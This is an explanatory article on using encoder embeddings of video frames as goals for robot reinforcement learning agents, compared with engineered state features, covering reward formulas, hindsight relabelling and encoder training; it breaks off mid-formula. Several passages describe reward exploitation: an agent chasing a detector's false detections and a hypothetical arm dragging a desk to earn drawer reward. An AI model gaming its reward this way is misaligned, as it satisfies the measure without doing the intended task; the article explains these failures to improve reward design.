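# Visual embeddings of video frames as goals for agents, compared with engineered state features

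## Goals, states and frames: the basic setup

A visual goal is a picture or video frame of the situation a machine should bring about. For example, a person might photograph a desk with its drawer open and give the photograph to the program that controls a robot arm, which should then make the desk match the photograph. A neural network, the *encoder*, turns both this *goal frame* and the robot's current camera view into long lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and the distance between the two embeddings measures progress. The older approach states the goal in quantities chosen by an engineer, such as "drawer open by 20 centimetres". Both approaches use nearly the same methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by a score.

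The program is the *agent*. At each time step it receives an *observation* (a camera image, perhaps with readings from the robot's joints) and picks an *action*, typically a small movement of the gripper. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has received. After each step the agent gets a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through a case where each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This favors policies that reach the reward sooner.

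A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an extra input, so one trained network can open a drawer or move a mug, depending on the goal it is given. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993, and the single network with a goal input to Schaul and colleagues in 2015.

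### The desk and the picture of the desk

Most of what follows uses the example of a robot arm beside a desk. The desk has a drawer and a mug on top, and a fixed camera points at the whole scene. The *state of the world* is everything about this scene that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, how far the drawer is open, where the mug is, and how stiffly the drawer runs. The camera captures much less than this, only a grid of coloured pixels showing the scene from one side.

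Murphy writes $w_t$ for the hidden world state at time $t$ and $o_t$ for the observation. Many world states can produce the same image, which he calls perceptual aliasing. His example is a picture of a door, which could belong to many places, each of which may need a different action. Similarly, the desk's closed drawer gives the same frame whether the mug is inside it or in another room.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of test environments for goal-reaching agents, includes a simulated scene similar to this desk, with a robot arm, a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock and unlock things. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical task there as unlocking the drawer, opening it, putting the cube inside and closing it again. The agent gets the scene either as 40 numbers taken from the simulator or as a colour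 image of 64 by 64 pixels, which comes to 12,288 numbers. The image can still contain less of the information that matters, because the cube may be hidden from the camera. Park and colleagues added invisible walls to keep the cube in view, found that some blind spots remained, and filtered those rare cases out of the data.

### One formula for both kinds of goal

An *engineered state feature* is a quantity that a person chooses and defines, such as a joint angle or an object's coordinates. For the desk, an engineer might choose the drawer's opening, the mug's distance from the left edge and its distance from the front edge, all in centimetres. The map $\varphi$ takes a situation $s$ to the vector of these three values. At the start, $\varphi(s) = (0, 40, 25)$. The target, with the drawer open and the mug where it was, is $z_g = (20, 40, 25)$.

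Colas and colleagues give the general form. Choose a map $\varphi$, a target vector $z_g$ and a distance $D$, and reward the agent in one of two ways:

$$r_{\text{dense}}(s) = -D(\varphi(s), z_g)$$

$$r_{\text{sparse}}(s) = 1 \text{ if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

(They also allow a constant factor in front of the dense reward.) Suppose $D$ is Euclidean distance and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 1 centimetre. The agent starts 20 centimetres from the target. It pulls the drawer out by 12 centimetres and knocks the mug 6 centimetres to the right on the way, which gives $(12, 46, 25)$ and a distance of $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$. The dense reward rises from −20 to −10, while the sparse reward stays at 0.

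Sparse rewards are usually criticised for this flatness. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls them inefficient for training because the agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal, and presents the distance-based reward as the remedy. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2021) uses a slightly different convention, with a sparse reward of 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside it. With discounting, both this version and the 0-or-1 version favour getting inside the tolerance early and staying there.

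Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a pair of a target vector and a function that measures progress towards it. The target vector alone doesn't determine how much each feature counts. If the engineer adds the mug's rotation to the state features and measures it in degrees, turning the handle by 30 degrees counts as a larger error than leaving the drawer shut.

Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, avoid the mismatch between angles and lengths by measuring a cube's pose error as a single length. They track the cube's centre and four of its corners, and combine the errors of all five points. Twisting the cube displaces its corners, so the tolerance needs no separate angle. They chose the points, the way to combine the errors and the tolerance by hand, setting the tolerance at 5 centimetres for a cube that an arm pushes across a table, 2 centimetres for a cube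 that a robot hand turns over in its fingers, and 1 centimetre for a sphere.

An embedding can replace the three desk numbers in the same formula. $\varphi$ is then the encoder applied to the camera's frame, and $z_g$ is the same encoder applied to the goal frame. Embeddings come in two common shapes. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), each frame becomes a single vector of 192 numbers, and the score is the squared Euclidean distance to the goal frame's vector. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the encoder divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and produces 1,280 numbers for each patch, or 327,680 in all, and the score is the mean squared difference from the goal frame's grid. None of these numbers has a unit or a name, and nobody assigned any of them to a particular feature such as the drawer.

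The distance between two embeddings is the *latent distance*. Besides Euclidean distance, researchers use the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) and one minus the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which depends only on the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. An agent can use the resulting score as a reward while it learns a policy. It can also search for actions with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next embedding from the present one and an action; the *cross-entropy method* (CEM) is one such search, which samples action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again around them.

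### Who chooses the map

So the two kinds of goal have the same form but differ in how $\varphi$ is chosen. Either an engineer writes it down, or training fits it to a large number of images under an objective that isn't specific to this desk. Training objectives differ, and the choice of objective matters a good deal. The learned $\varphi$ also includes the camera's step from scene to image. An engineered $\varphi$ can use the mug's true position when a simulator supplies it, whereas an encoder starts from the frame and cannot recover information the frame lacks.

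A neural network can also produce engineered state features. Shcherba and colleagues train a network that takes camera images and outputs object positions and velocities in physical units, and a controller trained on those same quantities then moves the robot. On a real arm, this succeeded in 76% of trials. The features count as engineered because people decided what each output would mean before the network existed.

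A simpler option is to make $\varphi$ the identity function and compare raw pixels. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) argues against this because the resulting reward has little to do with the distance between the underlying world states. On the desk, a change in the light can alter more pixels than opening a drawer. This problem was the original reason for learning a more compact space in which to set goals.

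Whoever chooses $\varphi$, the formula rewards a small $D$, but $D$ can be small when the agent is still many steps from the goal. The number of steps the agent needs to get from one situation to another is the *reachability distance*. If the gripper is just outside the drawer front and the target is just inside, they are only a centimetre or two apart in coordinates, and the distance between the frames may be similarly small, but the arm has to back off, pull the drawer open and reach in from above. A high score for behaviour that did not achieve the goal is a *false positive*.

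### Three things called "internal state"

Writers on this subject often refer to the agent's internal state, and the phrase covers at least three different things.

The *privileged state* is the set of exact values that a simulator has and a camera does not supply. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists link velocities, contact forces, object poses, terrain geometry and the parameters that generated the scene. Strictly, this state belongs to the simulated world and is not internal to the agent. Engineers use it freely in training, for example to train a teacher policy whose behaviour a camera-based student then copies. They have to keep it out of the student's inputs because the real robot will not have it.

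*Proprioception* is the robot's measurement of its own body: joint positions, joint speeds and how wide the gripper is open. Real hardware provides these values. In the cube-pushing task of Shcherba and colleagues, the controller takes 66 numbers, 30 of which the robot measures itself. Another 21 describe the cube and 15 describe its position relative to the goal, and a physical robot has to get those 36 from the cameras.

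The last is a learned vector that the agent computes from its observations, which is what Murphy means by the term. In his scheme, the agent predicts its next internal state from the current one and the action it took, then corrects the prediction with the embedding of the new frame. The vector can therefore retain information from earlier frames. If the agent saw the mug go into the drawer, the vector can still encode that fact after the drawer closes, while the embedding of the current frame encodes only a closed drawer. *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes an observation feature from an internal predictive state, which serve different purposes when the camera misses part of the scene.

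The encoder turns a goal frame into an embedding, which an agent can compare directly only with other embeddings from the same encoder. The agent can't compare privileged state with that embedding directly, so somebody has to supply target values for the state or train a network to estimate them from the frame.

Proprioception also needs its own target. The planners in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) add two terms, one for the image and one for the robot's body, and give the body term a weight of 0.1. In the desk example, whoever photographs the open drawer would also have to record the arm's readings at that moment. The same limit applies to other sensors. The robot in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) has touch sensors, and its world model uses them to predict the effects of contact, but the goal is an image, so the comparison is purely visual.

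Whether an agent can compare a learned state vector directly with the goal frame's embedding depends on how it builds that vector. If the vector is simply the embedding of the current frame, as in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the agent can compare the two directly. If the vector also carries memory, the two are different kinds of vector and the agent must convert one first. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) converted in both directions in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. For their cosine reward, they inferred a memory-style state from the goal frame's embedding and compared it with the agent's state. For a second reward, which estimates the number of steps to the goal, they predicted an embedding from the agent's state, specifically to remove the extra information that memory had added.

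### Checking what an embedding holds

The numbers in an embedding are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to find out what information they contain. A *linear probe* is a linear regression that predicts a known quantity, such as how far the drawer is open, from an encoder's frozen embeddings. Researchers fit the probe on some frames and test it on others. The usual score is $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), probes recovered the state of a simulated block-pushing task with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

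*Rank correlation* tests the latent distance itself by comparing how many pairs of situations are ordered by latent distance with how they are ordered by true distance. Spearman's version is +1 when the two orders agree completely, 0 when they have no consistent relation and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

An encoder can do well on the first test and badly on the second. If opening the drawer changes only a few of the 192 numbers, and only slightly, a regression can still give those numbers large weights. The latent distance weights all 192 equally, so the drawer barely affects it.

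## What a goal frame says that a list of features does not, and the reverse

Suppose someone wants the desk drawer open and doesn't care about anything else. The feature goal is an opening of 20 centimetres, with a tolerance of 1 centimetre. The goal frame is a photograph of the desk with the drawer open that far. The photograph also shows the mug, the parked robot arm, the wood grain and the afternoon light, and nothing in it indicates that only the drawer matters.

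We can judge four camera frames from later attempts both ways. All the numbers are invented, including the threshold: the frame goal counts as reached when the latent distance to the photograph is below 0.10.

| Test frame | Drawer opening | Feature goal | Latent distance | Frame goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer right, mug moved 15 cm | 20.3 cm | reached | 0.18 | not reached |
| Drawer wrong, everything else identical | 12.0 cm | not reached | 0.06 | reached |
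| Drawer right, desk lamp switched on | 20.1 cm | reached | 0.31 | not reached |
| Drawer right, arm parked on the other side | 19.8 cm | reached | 0.24 | not reached |

The frame goal gives the wrong answer in every row. This is a deliberately bad case, and an encoder that responds strongly to drawers and weakly to light would do better. But with these numbers, no threshold could classify all four attempts correctly, because the failed attempt is the closest to the photograph. Any threshold loose enough to pass a successful attempt would also pass the failed one.

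The result in the first row is debatable. If the person wanted the drawer open and the mug left alone, the frame goal correctly failed that attempt, whereas the feature goal would have passed it even if the mug lay broken on the floor. The engineer can add the mug's position to the feature list, but has to think of it first. A photograph includes the mug without anyone having to think of it, but also gives no way to leave it out.

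Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a set of tight or loose constraints on the state of the world. They put image goals at the tight end, treating each as a single target point. Target coordinates for a few blocks fix only part of the state, and an instruction such as "find a red object or a wooden one" is looser still. Engineered goals nearly always leave most of the state free. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of a goal for a robot's centre of mass that ignores the position of its limbs.

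### Property by property

| | Engineered state features | Goal frame |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each new task | Choose features, target and tolerance, and often build something to measure them | Produce one picture of the result |
| Sensors at run time | Whatever measures each feature, such as a sensor on the drawer rail or a pose estimator | A camera with roughly the view that the goal picture has |
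| Units and tolerance | Physical units, so 1 cm means the same everywhere | No units, so the threshold has to come from trials |
| Reading and correcting | Read the number, change the number | People can read the picture but not the embedding, and a correction takes a new picture |
| Left out | Anything the engineer did not list | Anything the camera does not show, such as weight, force or the contents of a closed drawer |
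| Included unintentionally | Mistakes of the measuring device | Light, background, clutter, the arm's pose |

Frames are attractive mainly because they take less engineering work per task. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré et al., 2018) describes the usual practice up to then, in which an external program tracked every object in the camera images and passed the agent a list of positions. The paper points out that the designer may not understand the robot's surroundings well enough to choose that list. The choice is easy for a drawer but much harder for a folded cloth, which can bend anywhere and hides most of its surface. If the goal is a photograph of the folded cloth, an engineer doesn't have to pick points on the cloth, find them in the image when a fold covers them, or decide which wrinkles matter.

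A photograph only partly solves the problem of specifying a tidy desk as a goal. Thousands of arrangements count as tidy, and the photograph shows one of them. An agent that minimises the distance to that image has to put the stapler where it appears in the photograph.

Someone also has to produce the goal image. In *Goal representations for instruction following*, He and Myers (2023) note that this would likely mean doing the task first, and that most people would find it easier to describe what they want in words. Their system, GRIF, accepts either a goal image or a written instruction. They trained it on recordings of a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, 7,000 with a written instruction and 47,000 without, and tested it on 15 tasks in three real scenes. A policy trained only on the recordings with instructions completed none of the tasks, while GRIF could follow instructions and handle objects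 well. So the goal images were mostly useful for learning from recordings without instructions, and users could still give commands in language.

A goal image includes details that aren't part of the goal, and GRIF addresses this in two ways. First, it matched each instruction to a pair of images, the starting view and the goal view, rather than to the goal view alone. Instructions often describe a change, and with a pair the network can discard most of what the images contain. On the desk, a photograph of the closed drawer next to one of the open drawer would identify the drawer as the thing to change. Second, GRIF changed the mismatched examples used in training, which rewarded the network for telling matching instructions and images from mismatched ones. When the mismatched examples came from anywhere in the data, the network often learned to recognise the scene and ignored the task. GRIF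 fixed this by drawing up to half of them from the same scene, so that recognising the kitchen no longer helped.

Using frames as goals also makes video of people useful. A frame contains no motor commands, so a clip of a person opening a drawer can supply a goal picture or help to train an encoder. Training a policy by imitation requires recorded actions as well. The policy in GRIF could learn from 47,000 recordings without instructions because they came from a robot and included its actions. Myers and He list human video as future work, but for teaching the network what instructions mean rather than how to move.

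Because latent distance has no physical units, it is hard to decide how close to the goal counts as done. A person can measure whether a drawer is within 1 centimetre of its target position. A latent distance of 0.10 might correspond to 1 centimetre of drawer on one desk and 8 centimetres on a desk with a darker front. The only way to find out is to collect and compare frames with known drawer openings, which requires measuring the engineered feature.

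### Every visited frame can serve as a goal

Frames have another advantage when rewards are so sparse that an agent may never earn one during training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by changing the goal after the attempt. In the paper's example, a hockey player shoots at the net and misses to the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so a learner can record the attempt as a successful shot at a net in that position.

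In *hindsight relabelling*, the agent pursues a goal and stores every step of the attempt in memory with that goal. It then stores the same steps again with a goal that the attempt did reach, and recomputes the rewards. If the agent tried to open a drawer 20 centimetres and stopped at 12, the second copy is a successful example of opening it 12 centimetres. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the drawer responds to them. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the agent would not choose under the new goal.

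Andrychowicz and colleagues show the effect with a toy problem. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 on every step until the row matches a target pattern. A standard deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, solved this for rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved rows of 50. A row of 50 bits has about $10^{15}$ patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never reach the target, but every attempt ends in some pattern, and the agent can learn from the attempt how to reach that pattern.

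Relabelling needs a rule that returns, for any situation, a goal which that situation satisfies. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists this among its method's assumptions, along with a reward that is either success or failure. With engineered features, the rule is a measurement, so something has to record, for example, how far a drawer is open throughout training. Frames need no separate measurement, because any frame the camera took shows a situation the agent reached and can serve as the goal for it.

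*120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) applies this to a robot that navigates to the place shown in a photograph. The robot explores without a task, and an encoder converts its frames to embeddings. For each moment $t$ in the stored data, training then draws a goal in one of two ways. It may take the embedding from $k$ steps later in the same run, with probability

$$P(K = k) = p^{\,k-1}(1-p),$$

which favours the near future. (With $p = 0.9$, to pick a value, the average goal lies 10 steps ahead.) Or it may take any embedding from a pool of possible goals, all equally likely. The policy receives the last four embeddings together, since a single frame doesn't show how fast the robot is moving, and the test of success is their average cosine similarity to the goal.

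But a relabelled frame shows the whole scene. An attempt that stopped the drawer at 12 centimetres and knocked the mug over becomes an example of how to leave the drawer at 12 centimetres, the mug on its side and the arm in that exact pose, so the agent spends effort learning to reproduce accidents.

Full state vectors have the same problem. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) solve it in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* by attaching a *query* to each goal, a row of zeros and ones that marks which variables count. For the desk's three features (drawer opening and the mug's two coordinates), the target $(20, 40, 25)$ with the query $(1, 0, 0)$ means any situation with the drawer open 20 centimetres, wherever the mug is. They tested this on OGBench tasks with five algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It improved results where irrelevant parts of the state had been hurting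 the agent's performance, and one trained network could handle different queries without further training.

A query like this requires knowing which numbers represent which variable. In an embedding of 192 numbers, the drawer may slightly affect all of them, in which case no row of zeros and ones can isolate it. Training with state labels can reserve some of the numbers for the drawer, but producing those labels requires measuring the drawer's state.

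### Learned goal spaces in 2018

Two studies from the French research institute Inria tested how far a learned space could replace an engineered one when the agent sets its own goals. The exploration task was for a simulated arm with seven joints to discover as many ways as possible of moving an object.

Péré and colleagues gave the arm a ball in one environment and an arrow in the other. The engineered goals were the ball's two coordinates, or the arrow's two coordinates and its angle. For the learned goals, the program first took 70 by 70 pixel images of the object in random places and compressed each into a few numbers. Exploration then ran the same way for both kinds of goal. The program picked a target point in the goal space, found the earlier attempt whose result came closest, repeated its motor settings with some random variation, and stored the new result. The score measured how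 evenly the results were spread over everything the arm could physically achieve.

Four of the five image compression methods tested did as well as the engineered features or better. The fifth, a variational autoencoder with an extra transformation called a radial flow, did badly. A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. In one pair of example runs, the agent using the plain variational autoencoder found about 2,400 ways of moving the ball, compared with about 1,600 for the agent using the engineered coordinates.

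The learned spaces that did best had ten dimensions, though the ball needs only two. Péré and colleagues explain that the extra dimensions raised the share of targets beyond the arm's reach, and that aiming at these impossible targets pushed the ball out towards the edge of the possible ones. The result therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that the learned spaces described the ball better. When the researchers cut the space to two dimensions, two of the methods did worse on the ball task and two others performed almost identically to the engineered features. The images were also unusually clean, with one object, a plain background and an invisible arm, so the program had almost nothing to include by accident.

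In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) added a second ball that moved at random and that the arm could neither grasp nor push. They compared a standard variational autoencoder, whose numbers each mixed information about both balls, with a variant called the β-VAE, which tends to make each number depend on one property of the scene, such as the horizontal position of one ball. Researchers call such a space *disentangled*.

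They also divided the embedding into small groups of numbers, called modules. On each attempt, the program chose a module and set a target for its numbers only, so the rest of the embedding could take any value. This is much like a query with zeros in it. The program picked a module at random a tenth of the time, and otherwise favoured modules in which its attempts had recently been getting closer to their targets. Practice could not improve its control of the wandering ball, which moved by itself, so the program soon chose that ball's modules less often.

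Each combination had 20 runs of 10,000 attempts, and the score was the number of cells the movable ball visited on a 30 by 30 grid. With the disentangled encoder, modules matched the engineered version, which had the true positions of both balls, and clearly beat a single goal over the whole embedding. With the standard encoder, modules did worse than a single goal. Each module held only part of the movable ball's position, along with some noise from the wandering ball, and the program's measure of progress drifted randomly.

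So a learned goal space could match an engineered one in a scene with a distraction, provided that the encoder had separated the objects. That separation was easier than it would be on a real desk, because the training images placed the two balls independently and uniformly across the scene. On a desk, things move together; the arm, for example, is nearly always next to the drawer when the drawer opens. The embedding grids that planners now compare can also contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, whereas the first of these studies used ten at most, and nobody sorts these larger grids into modules by object.

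### Masks, positions and pictures of the target

A more recent comparison sets several kinds of goal side by side on the same robots. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, had two simulated arms reach for one of several objects on a table, with a camera mounted near the gripper. A third simulated robot drove on wheels towards a coloured sticker on a wall. Each agent received the camera's images and one of five goals:

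- a mask, which is a black-and-white image with a white box over the target, redrawn at every time step
- a one-hot label, 20 numbers of which a single one is 1 and identifies the object
- the target's exact position in three dimensions, taken from the simulator's privileged state
- 512 numbers from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, computed from a text description of the object
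- a close-up photograph of the target.

The reward for all five was the negative distance to the target, again taken from the simulator, plus a bonus of 5 for getting within 10 centimetres. Every version had eleven training runs of 300,000 steps. The arms trained on fifteen household objects, and Shahriar and colleagues held back five more for testing.

Agents given masks learned fastest on all three robots. On the arms, they ended at about the same level as agents given exact positions. In later tests, the mask agents were 99.9% accurate on both familiar and new objects, while the exact-position agents were 98.9% accurate on familiar objects and 98.8% on new ones. On the wheeled robot, the exact-position agent finished slightly ahead because it always had the sticker's location, while the mask agent had to turn until the sticker came into view. Shahriar and colleagues describe learning with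 the other three versions, including the photograph, as poor.

This result counts against giving a policy a goal image as input. The photograph was close to being a goal frame, since a camera near the gripper sees roughly a close-up of the object when the arm arrives, yet the policy made little use of it. This is probably because a photograph, like a label or a description, only identifies the object, while masks and positions give its location. Given only the object's identity, the policy has to learn from the reward alone how to find the object in its own view. Every agent in this comparison got its reward from the simulator's exact distances. The study didn't measure the latent distance between the camera's view and the photograph, so it doesn't test whether such a distance would work as a reward or as a guide for planning.

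The mask is also an engineered state feature in the form of an image. People decided that white pixels mark the target, and a simulator, a colour filter or, on a real robot, an object detector has to draw them. The study mostly shows that engineered features can be supplied as images instead of coordinates and keep their advantages, including a clear meaning and no dependence on what the object looks like.

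Shahriar and colleagues then took the reward from the mask as well. If $R'$ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, the reward is

$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1.$$

As the arm approaches, the object fills more of the view. The reward is 0.24 when the object's mask covers 5% of the image and 0.76 when it covers 20%, so it rises steeply while the target is still small and far away. Agents trained on this reward reached the objects about as quickly as agents trained on exact distances. The reward works only with a camera that moves with the robot, because the mug's mask would hardly change size from the fixed camera over the desk.

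### How engineered goals fail

An engineered goal went wrong in a harder task from the same study, in which the arm had to grasp an object and lift it 30 centimetres. One version used the object's exact position as the goal and rewarded the arm for reducing the distance from gripper to object, with further rewards for touching and lifting. Only two of its eleven runs passed 90% success. In the failed runs, the gripper hovered near the object and never picked it up. The distance was exact, but it was the wrong variable because it doesn't depend on which way the fingers point. An engineer noticed this omission and made the mask version give its reward only when the mask lay in the part of the image between the fingers. Nine of that version's eleven runs passed 90%.

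Measurement is another weak point. On a real robot, the object's position has to come from depth cameras and several stages of processing, and Shahriar and colleagues cite work showing that distance, shiny or transparent surfaces and changing light reduce accuracy. Detectors also make mistakes. A real arm learning from scratch to reach for objects had a good policy after 60,000 steps with masks from the detector Detic, but never learned to reach them with masks from another detector, Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO often marked things that weren't the target, and because the reward came from the mask, the agent went after the false detections.

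Yet Grounding DINO had worked well on another arm, whose policy had finished training in simulation. That arm got within 15 centimetres of the target in 96% of 25 trials with familiar objects, and in 92% with each of two sets that included new ones. The comparison is loose because the arms, cameras and objects differed. A plausible reason for the gap is that a finished policy runs into a detector's mistakes only by chance, while a policy that is still learning is rewarded for finding them. The same would apply to any learned measure of success, including a latent distance.

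The reward formula can also have loopholes. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. In their own experiments, relabelling worked better with a plain success-or-failure reward than with a more informative one based on distance, and they suspect that such shaped rewards are often a compromise on what people want. In the desk example, the engineer might measure the drawer's opening as the distance from the drawer front to the wall behind the desk. An arm strong enough to drag the whole desk forward by 20 centimetres would then earn full reward with the drawer shut. The shifted desk would be obvious in a photograph. The engineer can close the loophole by changing one line of the program to measure from the desk's frame instead of the wall.

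## How encoders are trained, and what each makes count as near

How far apart an encoder places two photographs of a desk depends on how it was trained. Training adjusts a network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does at some task, such as rebuilding a picture or putting the frames of a video in order. Very few of these tasks involve a goal, but training on any of them places some frames close together and others far apart, and an agent that steers by latent distance has to use those distances.

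### Raw pixels

An agent could skip the encoder and compare frames pixel by pixel. Suppose a camera looks down on a white floor, a dark ball covers 30 pixels, and the goal frame shows the ball somewhere else. If the two positions don't overlap, 60 pixels differ between the frames, 30 where the ball is and 30 where it should be. The count is 60 whether the ball is just short of its goal or on the far side of the room, and it starts to fall only when the ball overlaps the target position.

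Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, recorded this effect with a simulated ball, viewed from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. A wall ran most of the way across the middle of the floor, so the ball had to go round it to reach some goals. In one successful run, the ball reached the goal position after 4 seconds and stayed there, swaying slightly. The pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the ball was almost at the goal. It never fell to zero, because no later frame matched the goal frame exactly. A reward based on this distance would give the agent no guidance for most of the route.

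They also plotted a learned distance for the same run. Their encoder $\phi$ came with a second network $f$ that predicts how an action changes the embedding. Training fitted both so that

$$\gamma^{\lVert f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_g) \rVert} \approx \gamma^{h},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $h$ is the smallest number of steps still needed to get from the current frame $o_t$ to the goal frame $o_g$. The training examples came from the agent's own runs through hindsight relabelling, with a frame up to 32 steps later as the goal. Along the successful run, the learned score followed $\gamma^h$, so it improved from the start.

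This is close to what a goal-reaching agent needs, because two frames count as near when the agent can get from one to the other quickly. But training the encoder requires a long record of this agent's actions in this scene. Even then, the agent had trouble reaching goals far round the other side of the wall. The objectives below need only images or video.

### Rebuilding the picture

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that had supplied learned goal spaces to the simulated arms at Inria. Its encoder $q$ turns an image $s$ into a range of likely embeddings $z$, and its decoder $p$ turns an embedding back into an image. Training maximises

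$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s)}\left[\log p(s \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid s) \,\Vert\, p(z)\right).$$

The first term is high when the rebuilt image matches the original. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes embeddings that stray from a standard bell curve $p(z)$. Because the encoder gives a range rather than a single point, the ranges of neighbouring embeddings overlap, and the decoder does best if overlapping embeddings stand for similar pictures. Frames therefore end up close together when the decoder would rebuild similar pictures from them, so a drawer open by 10 centimetres will usually land beside the same drawer open by 11.

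For most tasks, the training images were 10,000 frames from an arm that moved at random. The agent then learned with the negative latent distance to the goal frame as its reward. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward, and the agent learned faster with latent distance than with pixel distance. On a real arm, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal, compared with 14.9 centimetres for an agent that used pixel distance, over 15 trials each. The real-arm comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because the pixel agent also took raw images as input and relabelled its goals differently.

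The bell-curve penalty seems to matter. With an ordinary autoencoder, which only has to rebuild the image, the latent distance often led to no meaningful behaviour. With the penalty, an agent pushing two pucks even did better than one given their exact positions. Nair and colleagues suspect that the position-based reward had *local minima*, situations short of the goal where every small movement makes the score worse.

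An encoder trained to reconstruct images is still a poor guide to how close an agent is to its goal. The loss adds up errors over pixels, so a wide shadow can count for more than a small mug. Florensa and colleagues object that the loss doesn't reflect which situations are a few actions apart. The encoder also gives arbitrary embeddings for scenes unlike its training images, and a learning agent keeps reaching new scenes. Nair and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to train the encoder on frames the agent collected.

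### Frames close in time

Video frames come in a known order, which separate images lack. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) based a training objective on this order. In the original version, several cameras film the same action. Two frames taken at the same moment by different cameras form a matching pair, and a frame from another moment serves as the mismatch. Because the camera angle differs within the matching pair, it doesn't help identify the match, so the encoder has to pick up whatever changes over time, such as the position of a drawer.

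A simpler version needs only one camera. It takes three frames from a video, in the order $i$, $j$, $k$, and one frame from a different video. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, write the loss for one such set as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i, z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z')}},$$

where $z'$ is the embedding from the other video and $S$ is a similarity, for instance the negative distance. Suppose frame $i$ is at distance 1 from frame $j$, 3 from frame $k$ and 4 from the unrelated frame. The loss is then 0.17. If the first two distances were the other way round, the loss would be 2.17, and training would change the encoder to bring $j$ closer and move $k$ away.

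Time-contrastive training places frames near each other when one soon follows the other. It doesn't guarantee that the distance to the last frame falls steadily as the video plays, which a goal-reaching agent depends on. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a time-contrastive encoder on 100 demonstrations of a door opening in a simulated kitchen. On another demonstration, the distance to the last frame had many local minima. A robot trying to reduce this distance could get stuck at one of them, because the distance would have to rise before it could fall further.

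The original method also matched a robot's attempt to a demonstration by time, so frame 40 of one corresponded to frame 40 of the other. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) object that this is too restrictive for tasks that different agents do at different speeds. A person opens a drawer in a second or two, while a robot arm may take ten.

### Lining up videos of different bodies

A person and a robot differ in more than speed. In one of Zakka and colleagues' examples, a person putting five pens into a cup will probably scoop them up together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one. The hand and the gripper also look nothing alike. Their method, XIRL, trains an encoder on videos of many bodies doing the same task, without labels showing which frames correspond.

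The loss is called *temporal cycle-consistency*. Take a video $V$ of a hand opening a drawer and a video $U$ of a gripper opening one. Pick frame $t$ of $V$, and find its match in $U$ as a weighted average of all the embeddings in $U$, with the largest weights on the closest ones:

$$\tilde{u} = \sum_k \alpha_k U^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert V^t - U^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert V^t - U^j \rVert^2}}.$$

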